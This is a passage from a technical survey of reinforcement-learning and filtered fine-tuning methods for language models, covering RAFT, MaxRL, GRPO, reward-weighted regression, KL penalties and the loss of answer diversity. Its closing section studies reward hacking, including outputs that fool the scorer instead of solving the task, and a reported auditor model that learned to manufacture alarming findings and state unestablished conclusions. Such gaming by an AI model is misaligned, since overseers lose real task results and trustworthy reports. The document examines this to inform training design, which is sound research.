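| The same network, three rounds | 0.238 | 0.119 | 0.643 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 1.377 |
| Highest of four, two rounds | 0.003 | 0.437 | 0.560 | <0.0001 | 0.911 | 0.997 | 1.580 |
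| Threshold raised to 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 2.996 |

### Prompts without a success

A prompt adds nothing to the training set unless at least one of its samples passes. With four samples per round, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time adds nothing in 96% of rounds. If the developer pools all accepted outputs, a prompt with a 50% pass rate contributes an average of two examples per round and the 1% prompt contributes 0.04, so the easier prompt has fifty times the influence on training.

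*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT-type training as expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between inferring hidden data (here, the reasoning behind a correct answer) and fitting a model to it. It argues that the usual filtering step approximates the inference step too coarsely, because prompts with low acceptance rates need many more samples than the rest.

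Averaging the accepted outputs within each prompt, instead of pooling them, changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove it in a few lines. Let π be the current policy and s its pass rate on a prompt. Then

∇ log s = (1/s) Σ ∇π(y) = Σ (π(y)/s) ∇ log π(y)

where both sums run over passing outputs. The factor π(y)/s is the probability of y among the policy's own successes. The right-hand side is therefore the average log-likelihood gradient over successes, and following it raises the logarithm of the pass rate. The samples have to come from the current policy. On a fixed dataset this holds only for the first step, and after that the updates follow the forward KL to the old filtered model.

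A program can estimate this gradient without bias by sampling until it has a set number of successes. If it draws a fixed number of samples instead, it has to skip prompts where every sample fails, and the objective then only approximates the logarithm.

### Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what the fixed-sample version optimises and turns it into a training method, MaxRL. It starts from the series

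log s = −[(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + …]

The probability that k samples all fail is (1 − s)^k, so the gradient of log s is the sum, over all k ≥ 1, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1. Averaging over the successes among N samples gives exactly the first N terms in expectation. More samples per prompt therefore change the objective, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

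On any one prompt, all of these gradients are multiples of the gradient of the pass rate. The multiplier determines how much influence the prompt has:

| Pass rate | Ordinary expected reward | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, 16 samples | Log pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives extra weight to hard prompts, but also to those the model almost always solves. MaxRL subtracts the prompt's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

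The first experiment used image classification, where MaxRL can be compared with exact maximum likelihood training using cross-entropy. On ImageNet, MaxRL closely tracked cross-entropy training when given enough samples, while REINFORCE barely improved from its low initial pass rate. The second experiment trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters on a million different mazes, with 4 to 128 samples per maze. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze outperformed RLOO, a REINFORCE variant with a baseline, with 128 samples. MaxRL with 16 samples outperformed GRPO with 128.

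A third experiment trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes and lost much of their pass@k. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them at about 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the base model's for much of the run.

The largest runs used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts and 16 samples per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. Its pass@k was higher than both the base model's and the GRPO model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

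Higher pass@k need not mean more varied answers to each problem. On a single prompt, MaxRL only rescales the gradient, so it does not directly change the split between B and C. Its higher pass@k more likely comes from keeping more of the hard prompts solvable. During training, MaxRL produced at least one correct answer to a larger fraction of prompts than GRPO did. In the smaller experiments, GRPO and RLOO pushed per-prompt pass rates towards 0 and 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out.

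Davis and Recht see no theoretical reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain pass rate, because a sufficiently flexible model could reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt under either objective. The experiments give a practical reason, at least for small models with limited training, but they cover only binary rewards and fresh samples.

### RAFT against GRPO and REINFORCE

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* tests how much worse a model performs when training discards its incorrect responses. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on prompts from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts and four responses per prompt. RAFT trained only on the correct responses. RAFT++ also corrected for the small changes in the policy between sampling and updating, and clipped large corrections.

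They tuned each algorithm separately and averaged its accuracy over 16 responses per problem on three benchmarks: Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

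RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. Plain RAFT outperformed REINFORCE on LLaMA, even though REINFORCE also learned from failures. *Agent Q* had found that such methods tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, so implementation details probably matter. Clipping is one such detail, since RAFT with the correction but without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed at around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++'s entropy had fallen much faster than GRPO's, and its KL divergence from the initial policy had also risen faster early in training. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps maintain exploration. They also raised RAFT++'s upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which let it increase the probability of unlikely tokens further. Entropy then fell more slowly, and performance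 late in training improved. This supports the link between entropy and the slowdown, but it also shows that a developer can slow the fall in entropy without training on failures.

Their ablations started from plain REINFORCE with LLaMA and a reward of −1 for each failure. Discarding prompts whose four responses were all wrong gave the largest improvement. Discarding prompts whose responses were all correct had little effect by itself, but discarding both kinds, a method called Reinforce-Rej, kept entropy steadier and raised the reward slightly. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gave almost no improvement.

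The paper attributes GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE mainly to the prompts it implicitly discards. When all four responses to a prompt get the same reward, subtracting the mean leaves zero, so the prompt has no effect on the update. One ablation fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the mean from REINFORCE's rewards also cancels those prompts, yet that variant had a larger KL divergence and no higher reward. The harm from all-wrong prompts also depends on coding a failure as −1 instead of 0. The results justify discarding all-wrong prompts when failures carry a negative reward, but they don't fully explain why GRPO works.

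### Whether repeated rounds stay close to the reference model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning favours solutions near the original model even without a KL penalty, so models forget less of their other skills than in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, preserved the old skills much better than supervised fine-tuning.

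The supervised data for mathematics and science came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. For mathematics, the researchers drew up to 16 responses per problem and kept one with the correct answer. This is also filtered fine-tuning, but the samples come from another model, so the target can be far from what Qwen would have written. In a further comparison on the science questions, the source of the samples mattered more than the use of failures. Training only on the model's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that also used failures behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

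In a smaller experiment, a network had to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the language models. The researchers also built an "oracle" set of labels that were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original model's choices, which means they followed the original model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence for fine-tuning a model on its own filtered outputs, at least in a small network.

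The theory describes training as alternating between two projections. Filtering finds the distribution closest to the current policy among those whose outputs always pass, and fitting finds the policy with the smallest forward KL from that filtered distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that repeating these two steps converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL(policy‖reference) among those the network can represent.

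Their assumptions conflict if read literally. They require every policy to give every output some probability, but also require that some policy always passes, which is impossible if any output can fail. Allowing limits of policies resolves the conflict, and the result then agrees with the four-output example. A flexible network reaches the filtered model in one round. The network that cannot separate A from B ends up always producing C, which is the only always-passing policy it can approach.

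Policy-gradient training, however, takes small steps instead of completing each fit. In a network with one adjustable score per output and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities, an exact gradient step raises each passing output's score in proportion to that output's current probability. B's score therefore initially rises five times as fast as C's, and B's lead keeps growing. When the pass rate reaches 91%, C has 2.7% of the probability. At 99% it has 0.6%, compared with 16.7% in the filtered model, and in the limit B has all the probability. Gradient steps on the log pass rate follow the same path at a different speed.

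The proof allows imperfect fits only if the errors over all rounds have a finite sum. With steps of a fixed size, the errors here shrink roughly as one over the number of steps, so their sum grows without limit. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves a related result for RAFT in a simplified model of reasoning as a Markov chain, where training suppresses correct reasoning chains that are hard to reach in favour of easier ones. It also finds that it helps to reject prompts the model already answers correctly.

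A policy that always produces B is only 0.182 nats further from the reference model than the filtered model is. Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is therefore nearly true of the KL divergence in this example, even though training has eliminated C. The example also supports Kruszewski and colleagues' warning that without a KL penalty "no safeguard remains to preserve diversity". A policy can stay close enough to the reference model to keep its other skills and still lose most of its ways of solving the new task.

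## Weighting updates by raw reward or by successes only

Filtered fine-tuning gives every accepted output a weight of 1 and every rejected output a weight of 0. A developer can instead use the reward as the weight, so that an output with a reward of 0.8 counts for more than one with 0.6. If the samples are a fixed set from the reference model, training moves the model toward a fixed distribution, and adding a constant to every reward changes that distribution. If the samples are drawn fresh from the current policy, adding a constant does not change the average update.

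### Fixed samples from the reference model

Suppose training maximises the average of r(y) log policy(y) over outputs y drawn from the reference model p. This is the same as maximum likelihood on the distribution

target(y) = p(y) r(y) / (mean reward under p)

and so it minimises the forward KL from that target to the policy. In the four-output example, the products of probability and reward are 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. Dividing by the mean reward of 0.55 gives A 0.545, B 0.364, C 0.091 and D 0. D disappears because its reward is exactly zero, but A is still the most common answer even though it fails the threshold. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the target is the filtered model.

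When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sampler can produce the same distribution by accepting each output with probability equal to its reward. It would accept 55% of the reference model's outputs.

This target is slightly below the reward–KL frontier. At a divergence of 0.238 nats, its mean reward is 0.709, while the Boltzmann target's is 0.727.

Repeating the procedure gives an older reinforcement-learning method called reward-weighted regression. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) describes each round as drawing a batch from the current policy and fitting a new policy to maximise the reward-weighted log-likelihood. If every fit is perfect, the policy after k rounds is proportional to the reference probability times the kth power of the reward. Since rᵏ equals exp(k ln r), this is also the Boltzmann target for the log reward,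 with β = 1/k. After ten rounds, C has 63% of the probability.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted, one round | 0.545 | 0.364 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.709 | 0.455 | 0.238 |
| Reward-weighted, ten rounds | 0.038 | 0.336 | 0.626 | 0 | 0.918 | 0.962 | 1.58 |
| One round after adding 1 to every reward | 0.516 | 0.290 | 0.065 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.355 | 0.020 |

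(The mean reward in the last row uses the original rewards.)

Štrupl and colleagues proved that the rounds converge to the best possible policy, provided that each fit is exact. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, worked out how many rounds this takes. "Success conditioning" is their name for training a policy to imitate its own successful runs, and its update is the same as that of reward-weighted regression. When the policy makes a single choice, the mean reward is within ε of the best after at most

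ln((1 − D)/(Dε)) / ln E

rounds, where D is the starting probability of the best outputs and E is the highest reward divided by the second highest. In the example, D is 0.05 and E is 1.25. The formula guarantees a mean reward of at least 0.99 after 34 rounds, and in fact 21 are enough. The guarantee covers only outputs that the starting policy can produce, because multiplying a zero probability by a reward leaves it at zero.

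### The zero point of the reward

Adding 1 to every reward leaves the Boltzmann target unchanged but greatly changes the reward-weighted target. D's weight rises from 0 to 1 and C's from 1 to 2, so D's probability rises from 0 to 13% and the whole distribution stays close to the reference model's.

The constant also slows convergence. The ratio of the two highest rewards falls from 1.25 to 2/1.8, or 1.11, and the policy now needs 44 rounds instead of 21 to come within 0.01 of the best original reward. Brun and Sun assume rewards between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". That holds for the best policy, which stays the same when the rewards are shifted and rescaled, but the shift changes every update on the way there.

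Adding a large constant c to the reward has much the same effect as a KL penalty. Dividing each weight r + c by c gives 1 + r/c, which is close to exp(r/c), so one round comes close to the Boltzmann target with β = c. If c = kβ, the result of k rounds approaches the Boltzmann target for β as k grows. With c = 10 and 100 rounds, the example gives probabilities of 0.120 for A, 0.390 for B and 0.489 for C, compared with 0.098, 0.364 and 0.538 in the Boltzmann target at β = 0.1.

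The method does not work with negative rewards. Subtracting 0.7 from every reward gives −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, and the formula then returns "probabilities" of 0.333 for A, −0.167 for B, −0.1 for C and 0.933 for D. Subtracting the mean reward, 0.55, makes the formula divide by zero. In both cases the training objective has no maximum, because D's term, a negative number times log policy(D), grows without limit as D's probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering D's probability indefinitely. A developer who trains on a fixed dataset needs weights that are never negative, or some other limit on the updates, such as clipping.

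### Fresh samples and equal expected gradients

If the samples come from the current policy π, the gradient of the mean reward is

Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = average under π of r(y) ∇log π(y)

The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum of ∇π(y) over all outputs is zero. Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. It can reduce how much the gradient varies from sample to sample, which is why most algorithms use a baseline.

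On fixed samples, the constant cancels in the same way only for the first step. The average of ∇log π over the reference model's outputs is zero while the policy equals the reference model, but generally not once the policy has changed. From then on, the constant pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

For a binary reward, the cancellation means that training only on successes has the same expected gradient as training only on failures. Let s be the policy's pass rate. Positive-only training, such as RAFT, gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, so its expected gradient is the sum of ∇π(y) over passing outputs, which is ∇s. Negative-only training gives failures a weight of −1 and successes a weight of 0, so its expected gradient is −∇(1 − s), which is also ∇s. Both are ordinary policy-gradient training, with a baseline of 0 for positive-only and 1 for negative-only.

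Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the usual objective into these two halves and trained models on each. For a single prompt, their losses are −s and 1 − s, which differ by a constant, so the two methods would train identical models with unlimited samples and exact gradients. Any measured difference must come from the finite number of samples or from implementation details.

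### How sampling and implementation separate the two methods

Suppose the policy is still the reference model and has one adjustable score per output. A single sample can change the probability of C, the rare best answer.

- In positive-only training, C's score rises by 0.95 times the learning rate when the sample is C, which happens 5% of the time. It falls by 0.05 when the sample is B, which happens 25% of the time.
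- In negative-only training, C's score rises by 0.05 when the sample is A or D, which happens 70% of the time.

Positive-only and negative-only training have the same average, 0.035, but the standard deviation is 0.21 for positive-only and 0.023 for negative-only. About two in three batches of eight samples contain no C. In those batches, every B lowers C under positive-only training, while every failure raises C under negative-only training.

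The noise in positive-only training persists after the policy has learned to pass. Once every output passes, the expected gradient is zero, but each update still raises the probability of whichever output the policy happened to produce, so the odds of B against C drift at random. The drift slows when one of them dominates, so most of the time the policy produces mostly one output. Negative-only training makes no further updates once every output passes, because it has no failures to penalise.

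Four features of real training programs can separate the methods further:

1. Most programs take several steps on each batch, so the later steps use samples from an older policy. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one would restore the balance exactly if the ratio covered the whole response, but PPO and GRPO compute it token by token.
2. Clipping cuts off successes whose probability has risen too far and failures whose probability has fallen too far, and so treats the two kinds of sample differently.
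3. Dividing a response's loss by its length gives short responses more weight per token. The baseline no longer cancels, even on average.
4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward. With large groups, the successes then contribute √((1 − s)/s) ∇s and the failures √(s/(1 − s)) ∇s. On a prompt with a 1% pass rate, the factors are about 10 and 0.1, and at 99% they swap. Training on one half therefore emphasises hard prompts, and training on the other half emphasises easy ones.

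### Training without a KL penalty

Even with exact gradients, the path from the reference model depends on how the algorithm measures the size of a step. A natural gradient measures it by the change in the output distribution instead of the change in the network's weights. In the limit of small steps, each output's log-probability then changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's mean reward. The mean cancels when two outputs are compared, so after training for time t

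log-odds of y₁ against y₂ = reference log-odds + t (r(y₁) − r(y₂))

This is the ratio rule for the Boltzmann target with β = 1/t. An unpenalised run passes through the target for β = 0.5 at time 2 and the one for β = 0.1 at time 10. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a discrete-step version, in which each new policy is the old one multiplied by the exponential of the value. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural gradient has a similar form for softmax policies, known as soft policy iteration.

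With a binary reward, the path ends at the filtered model. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) proves more generally that, in tasks with many steps, this kind of training converges to the optimal solution with the highest entropy relative to the initial distribution, even though the objective has no term for this entropy.

Adding a KL penalty changes the speed along the path but not the path itself. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) sets up the equation for this case. Solving it shows that at time t the policy is the Boltzmann target with β replaced by

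β / (1 − exp(−βt))

For short runs this is about 1/t, and for long runs it approaches β. A run with β = 0.001 that stops at time 10 therefore ends at the target for β = 0.1005. When the penalty is very weak, the output distribution depends on the length of training and hardly at all on β.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) uses the same exponential formula for training with verifiable rewards. The theorem is stated with a KL anchor of strength β, but its formula contains no β and describes the path training follows without a KL penalty. In Liu's simplified model, where the policy chooses among a set of solution strategies, GRPO also stayed very close to this path, with probabilities that differed from the nearest exponential form by less than 0.0003 in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences).

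Liu also finds that entropy first rises if the high-reward outputs start with low probabilities, and otherwise falls from the beginning. With the binary reward in the four-output example, entropy starts at 1.165 nats, rises to 1.209 at time 1, then falls to 1.037 at time 2 and eventually to 0.451. An early rise in entropy therefore doesn't mean it will stay high.

Ordinary gradient ascent on the scores follows a different path, because it favours common outputs such as B over rare ones such as C. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the general rule for the log-odds of two outputs, which change at the rate

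π(y₁) a(y₁) − π(y₂) a(y₂)

where a is the reward minus the mean reward. With the graded reward, C has the largest advantage at the start, 0.45, but its rate is only 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225. A's rate is 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. C therefore loses ground to A at first, although its reward is higher by 0.4, and B pulls ahead of both.

The next table compares the two kinds of gradient under the binary reward, when each policy reaches a pass rate of 0.760.

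| | A | B | C | D | Mean graded reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, time 2 | 0.171 | 0.633 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.450 |
| Ordinary gradient on the scores | 0.147 | 0.715 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.705 | 0.760 | 0.495 |

The ordinary gradient has made C rarer than it was in the reference model, even though C always passes and the model's overall pass rate has more than doubled.

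The abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* claims more broadly that the log-odds change in proportion to the difference in reward under any optimisation algorithm, and that collapse is therefore inevitable. That rate holds for natural gradient, under which the odds between two equally good outputs never change. The paper's theorem does show B overtaking C, but only for ordinary gradient ascent. Updates to a large network match neither case exactly, because changing the weights for one response also changes the probabilities of many others.

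Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace the loss of variety to two biases. In their model, the developer samples responses from the base model, gives a reward of 1 to the correct ones in the sample and 0 to everything else, and moves to the KL-regularised optimum for these estimated rewards. One of these biases, selection bias, arises because common correct responses are more likely to be in the sample. Eight samples from the reference model include B 90% of the time but C only 34%. With β = 0.5, C's probability falls from 5% to 1.9% if the samples include B but not C, and rises to 12.7% if they include both.

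The other effect, reinforcement bias, raises each correct response's probability in proportion to its current value. With both B and C in the sample, B gains 0.383 and C gains 0.077. These gains are in the same five-to-one ratio as the starting probabilities, so the odds between B and C don't change. In Gai and colleagues' model, only selection bias can make one correct answer crowd out another. Ordinary gradient ascent follows a similar-sounding rule but adds another cause, which operates even with unlimited samples.

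### Experiments with successes only and failures only

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set. Each batch had 1,024 problems, with eight responses per problem. The PPO and GRPO runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but positive-only and negative-only training had none. All the methods clipped probability ratios at 0.2 and used each batch for several updates. The table gives pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

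| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Positive-only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Negative-only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Negative-only training gained nearly as much single-attempt accuracy as GRPO without reinforcing any correct answers. Its pass@256 on MATH matched the base model's, while positive-only training lost almost six points. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences in its last column amount to one to three problems. Entropy fell quickly in positive-only training, more slowly in PPO and GRPO, and hardly at all in negative-only training.

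They explain the difference by how a single update changes the next-token probabilities. Reinforcing a correct response raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. Penalising a wrong response lowers the probability of the sampled token and spreads the lost probability over the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities. This is accurate for a single sample, but the two updates agree on average over many samples, so the explanation depends on the noise and implementation details described above.

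Pass@k on a problem depends only on its pass rate, so pass@256 fell because the pass rate dropped on some problems, not because the model swapped one correct answer for another. Liu proves that training with exact gradients never lowers any pass rate if each prompt has its own policy. The drop therefore comes from noise or from the prompts sharing one network, where strengthening a strategy that suits most problems can weaken another that a few problems need.

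On Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, positive-only training did not improve the model, while negative-only training reached 94.0% on MATH, about the same as GRPO. But the model got worse when negative-only training continued for hundreds of steps. Zhu and colleagues' compromise gives successes a weight of 0.1 and failures a weight of −1, which is equivalent to a baseline of 0.91. It had the best or joint-best pass@1 on MATH and did not deteriorate in long runs.

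*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 other mathematics problems. It varied the settings of GRPO and also tried keeping only the tokens with non-negative advantages, or only those with non-positive advantages. The accuracy and pass@64 figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

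| | Entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO without clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| GRPO, upper clipping limit of 0.28 instead of 0.2 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

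Training on each half of the signal alone gave almost the same accuracy, but the final entropies differed by a factor of 60. The rows above these results support the view that implementation matters. Going from one update per batch to four cut the entropy by more than 80%, and raising the upper clipping limit by 0.08 increased it thirtyfold. Neither change affected which responses counted as correct. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the same limit for RAFT++.

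The high entropy did not help outside mathematics. On coding and instruction-following tests, training on non-positive advantages reduced pass@64 from the base model's 55.3% to 44.3%, while training on non-negative advantages reduced it to about 52.5%.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training on either half of the signal raised the reward, but less than training on both, and negative-only training matched DAPO at 32 attempts but did not beat it. On a model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, training on either half alone damaged the model's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training led the model to guess answers without working them out, and negative-only training eventually produced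 garbled text.

They also scaled the advantages of successes and failures separately, by factors between 0.2 and 5. Doubling the weight of successes had much the same effect as halving the weight of failures, so the ratio of the weights mattered more than their absolute size. Giving successes half the weight of failures produced the best result on validation problems. This reduces the weight of successes much less than Zhu and colleagues' factor of 0.1, although the two are not strictly comparable because DAPO had already centred the rewards.

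### When penalising failures feeds the top candidate

Lowering one output's probability raises the others, and the most likely output usually gains the most. If the reference model in the example produces D and training penalises it, the score of A, which also fails, rises by 0.50 times the learning rate, B's by 0.25 and C's by 0.05. The penalty flattens the distribution only when the sample is A.

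*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proved the corresponding result for next-token probabilities and called it the squeeze effect. Peng, Ren and colleagues then tracked the average probability of the first-ranked, second-ranked and lower-ranked tokens while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Probability moved towards the first-ranked token under GRPO. It moved there faster under positive-only training and more slowly under negative-only training.

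Their benchmark results partly confirm Zhu and colleagues' findings. Averaged over six mathematics tests, negative-only training raised Qwen's pass@256 from 76.4% to 80.3%, while positive-only training lowered it to 72.5%. Llama's scores differed much less, at 68.9% for the base model, 69.7% after negative-only training and 67.8% after positive-only training.

The recipe that weights successes by 0.1 made Qwen2.5-7B worse at logic puzzles. Before training, the model solved 3.1% of the puzzles in a set called SynLogic. GRPO raised this to 34.0% and positive-only training to 27.3%, but the weighted recipe lowered it to 0.8%. On BBH, a broader set of reasoning tasks, the weighted recipe lowered accuracy from 42.4% to 15.4%.

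The baseline probably explains the SynLogic result, though Peng and colleagues did not test this. At pass rate s, the average squared weight on a sample is s in positive-only training and 1 − s in negative-only training. When the pass rate is 3%, negative-only updates are nearly all large pushes away from wrong answers, and most of the probability removed from those answers goes to other wrong answers. When it is 63%, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started on MATH, there are fewer failures than successes, so penalising failures is less noisy than rewarding successes. A baseline near the current pass rate, such as GRPO's group mean, avoids both extremes.

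*GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that failures can reduce variety. It derives a formula for how much one response changes the policy's entropy under a small update. The change is proportional to the response's advantage times the amount by which its surprisal, −log π(y), exceeds the policy's entropy. Entropy therefore falls when the response is a success that was already likely or a failure that was already unlikely. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO had an average entropy of 0.053 on the paper's benchmarks. Removing some of the likely successes from each batch raised this to 0.214, and removing some of the unlikely failures instead raised it to 0.204. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks also improved, from 63.0% to 65.9% and 65.3% respectively.

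Both runs also recentred the remaining advantages, which proved essential. When Deng and colleagues removed likely successes without recentring, average accuracy fell to 16.0%. The remaining advantages then had a negative average, so each update raised the probability of every response outside the sample, whether good, bad or meaningless. Subtracting the unweighted average of the remaining advantages raised accuracy to 65.8%. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same method gave 52.2%, below ordinary GRPO's 54.1%. Weighting the average by each response's probability raised accuracy to 55.0%.

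## Choosing a method when the reward is imperfect

Some outputs score well without being good. A chatbot may pad its answers because raters prefer long ones, or a coding model may write code that detects the tests instead of fixing the bug. All the methods described so far make such outputs more common, because they respond only to the score. The size of the increase depends largely on whether the method uses how high the score is or only whether the output passed.

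### An exploit that outscores a real success

Suppose 27% of the reference model's outputs are real successes with a reward of 1.0, 3% exploit a flaw in the scorer and get 1.2, and 70% fail and get 0. The pass rate is 30%, as in the four-output example.

| | Success | Exploit | Failure | Exploits among high-scoring outputs | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.270 | 0.030 | 0.700 | 10% | 0 |
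| Pass/fail filter | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 10% | 1.204 |
| Raw-reward weighting, one round | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0 | 12% | 1.206 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.726 | 0.216 | 0.058 | 23% | 1.002 |
| Boltzmann target, β = 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.109 | 0.231 | 14% | 0.474 |
| Boltzmann target, β = 0.25 | 0.772 | 0.191 | 0.037 | 20% | 1.057 |
| Boltzmann target, β = 0.1 | 0.549 | 0.451 | 0.0001 | 45% | 1.611 |

The filter accepts exploits and successes alike, so the exploits' share stays at 10%. One round of raw-reward weighting multiplies the ratio of exploits to successes by 1.2, and ten rounds would bring the exploits' share to 41%. Under the Boltzmann target, the ratio rule gives a factor of exp(0.2/β), which is 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.1. Exploits outnumber successes when β is below about 0.09.

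In the last three rows, the mean score rises from 0.79 to 1.00 to 1.09, while the share of real successes rises and then falls. This is reward over-optimisation, where past some point a higher score means a worse model. As β shrinks, an output gains probability only while its reward is above the current mean, so successes start to lose probability when the mean score passes 1.0, at β ≈ 0.25. The success rate of best-of-n also peaks, at 73% with eight draws, then falls to 14% with 64, because a large batch nearly always contains an exploit.

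If the exploit instead earns a reward of 1.0, the same as a success, the Boltzmann target at β = 0.1 has 90% successes and 10% exploits, almost exactly like the filter. Best-of-n and raw-reward weighting also leave exploits at 10% of the high-scoring outputs. The methods disagreed only because of the 0.2 difference in reward, so a developer who distrusts differences between high scores can cap the reward to remove them, whichever method they use.

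Capping is a disadvantage when differences in reward reflect real differences in quality. In the four-output example, the Boltzmann target at β = 0.1 returns C about three times as often as the filter does. This favours the Boltzmann target if C really is the best answer, and the filter if C exploits a flaw in the reward.

Equal rewards also don't guarantee that training will keep the exploits at 10%. Suppose the exploit is a single stock response, while the successes and failures are spread over many responses, each with a probability of 0.1%. In a network with one adjustable score per output, ordinary gradient ascent initially raises the exploit's score 30 times as fast as any one success's. By the time the pass rate reaches 90%, about 95% of the passing outputs are exploits. Real networks share weights between similar responses, which should help the successes. But an exploit that works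 the same way everywhere also benefits from this sharing.

A model can learn to exploit even a binary reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model at Anthropic to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first used a graded score for how concerning the findings were, then a binary reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was more robust, though the researchers also had to include models with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare.

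### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against a known truth

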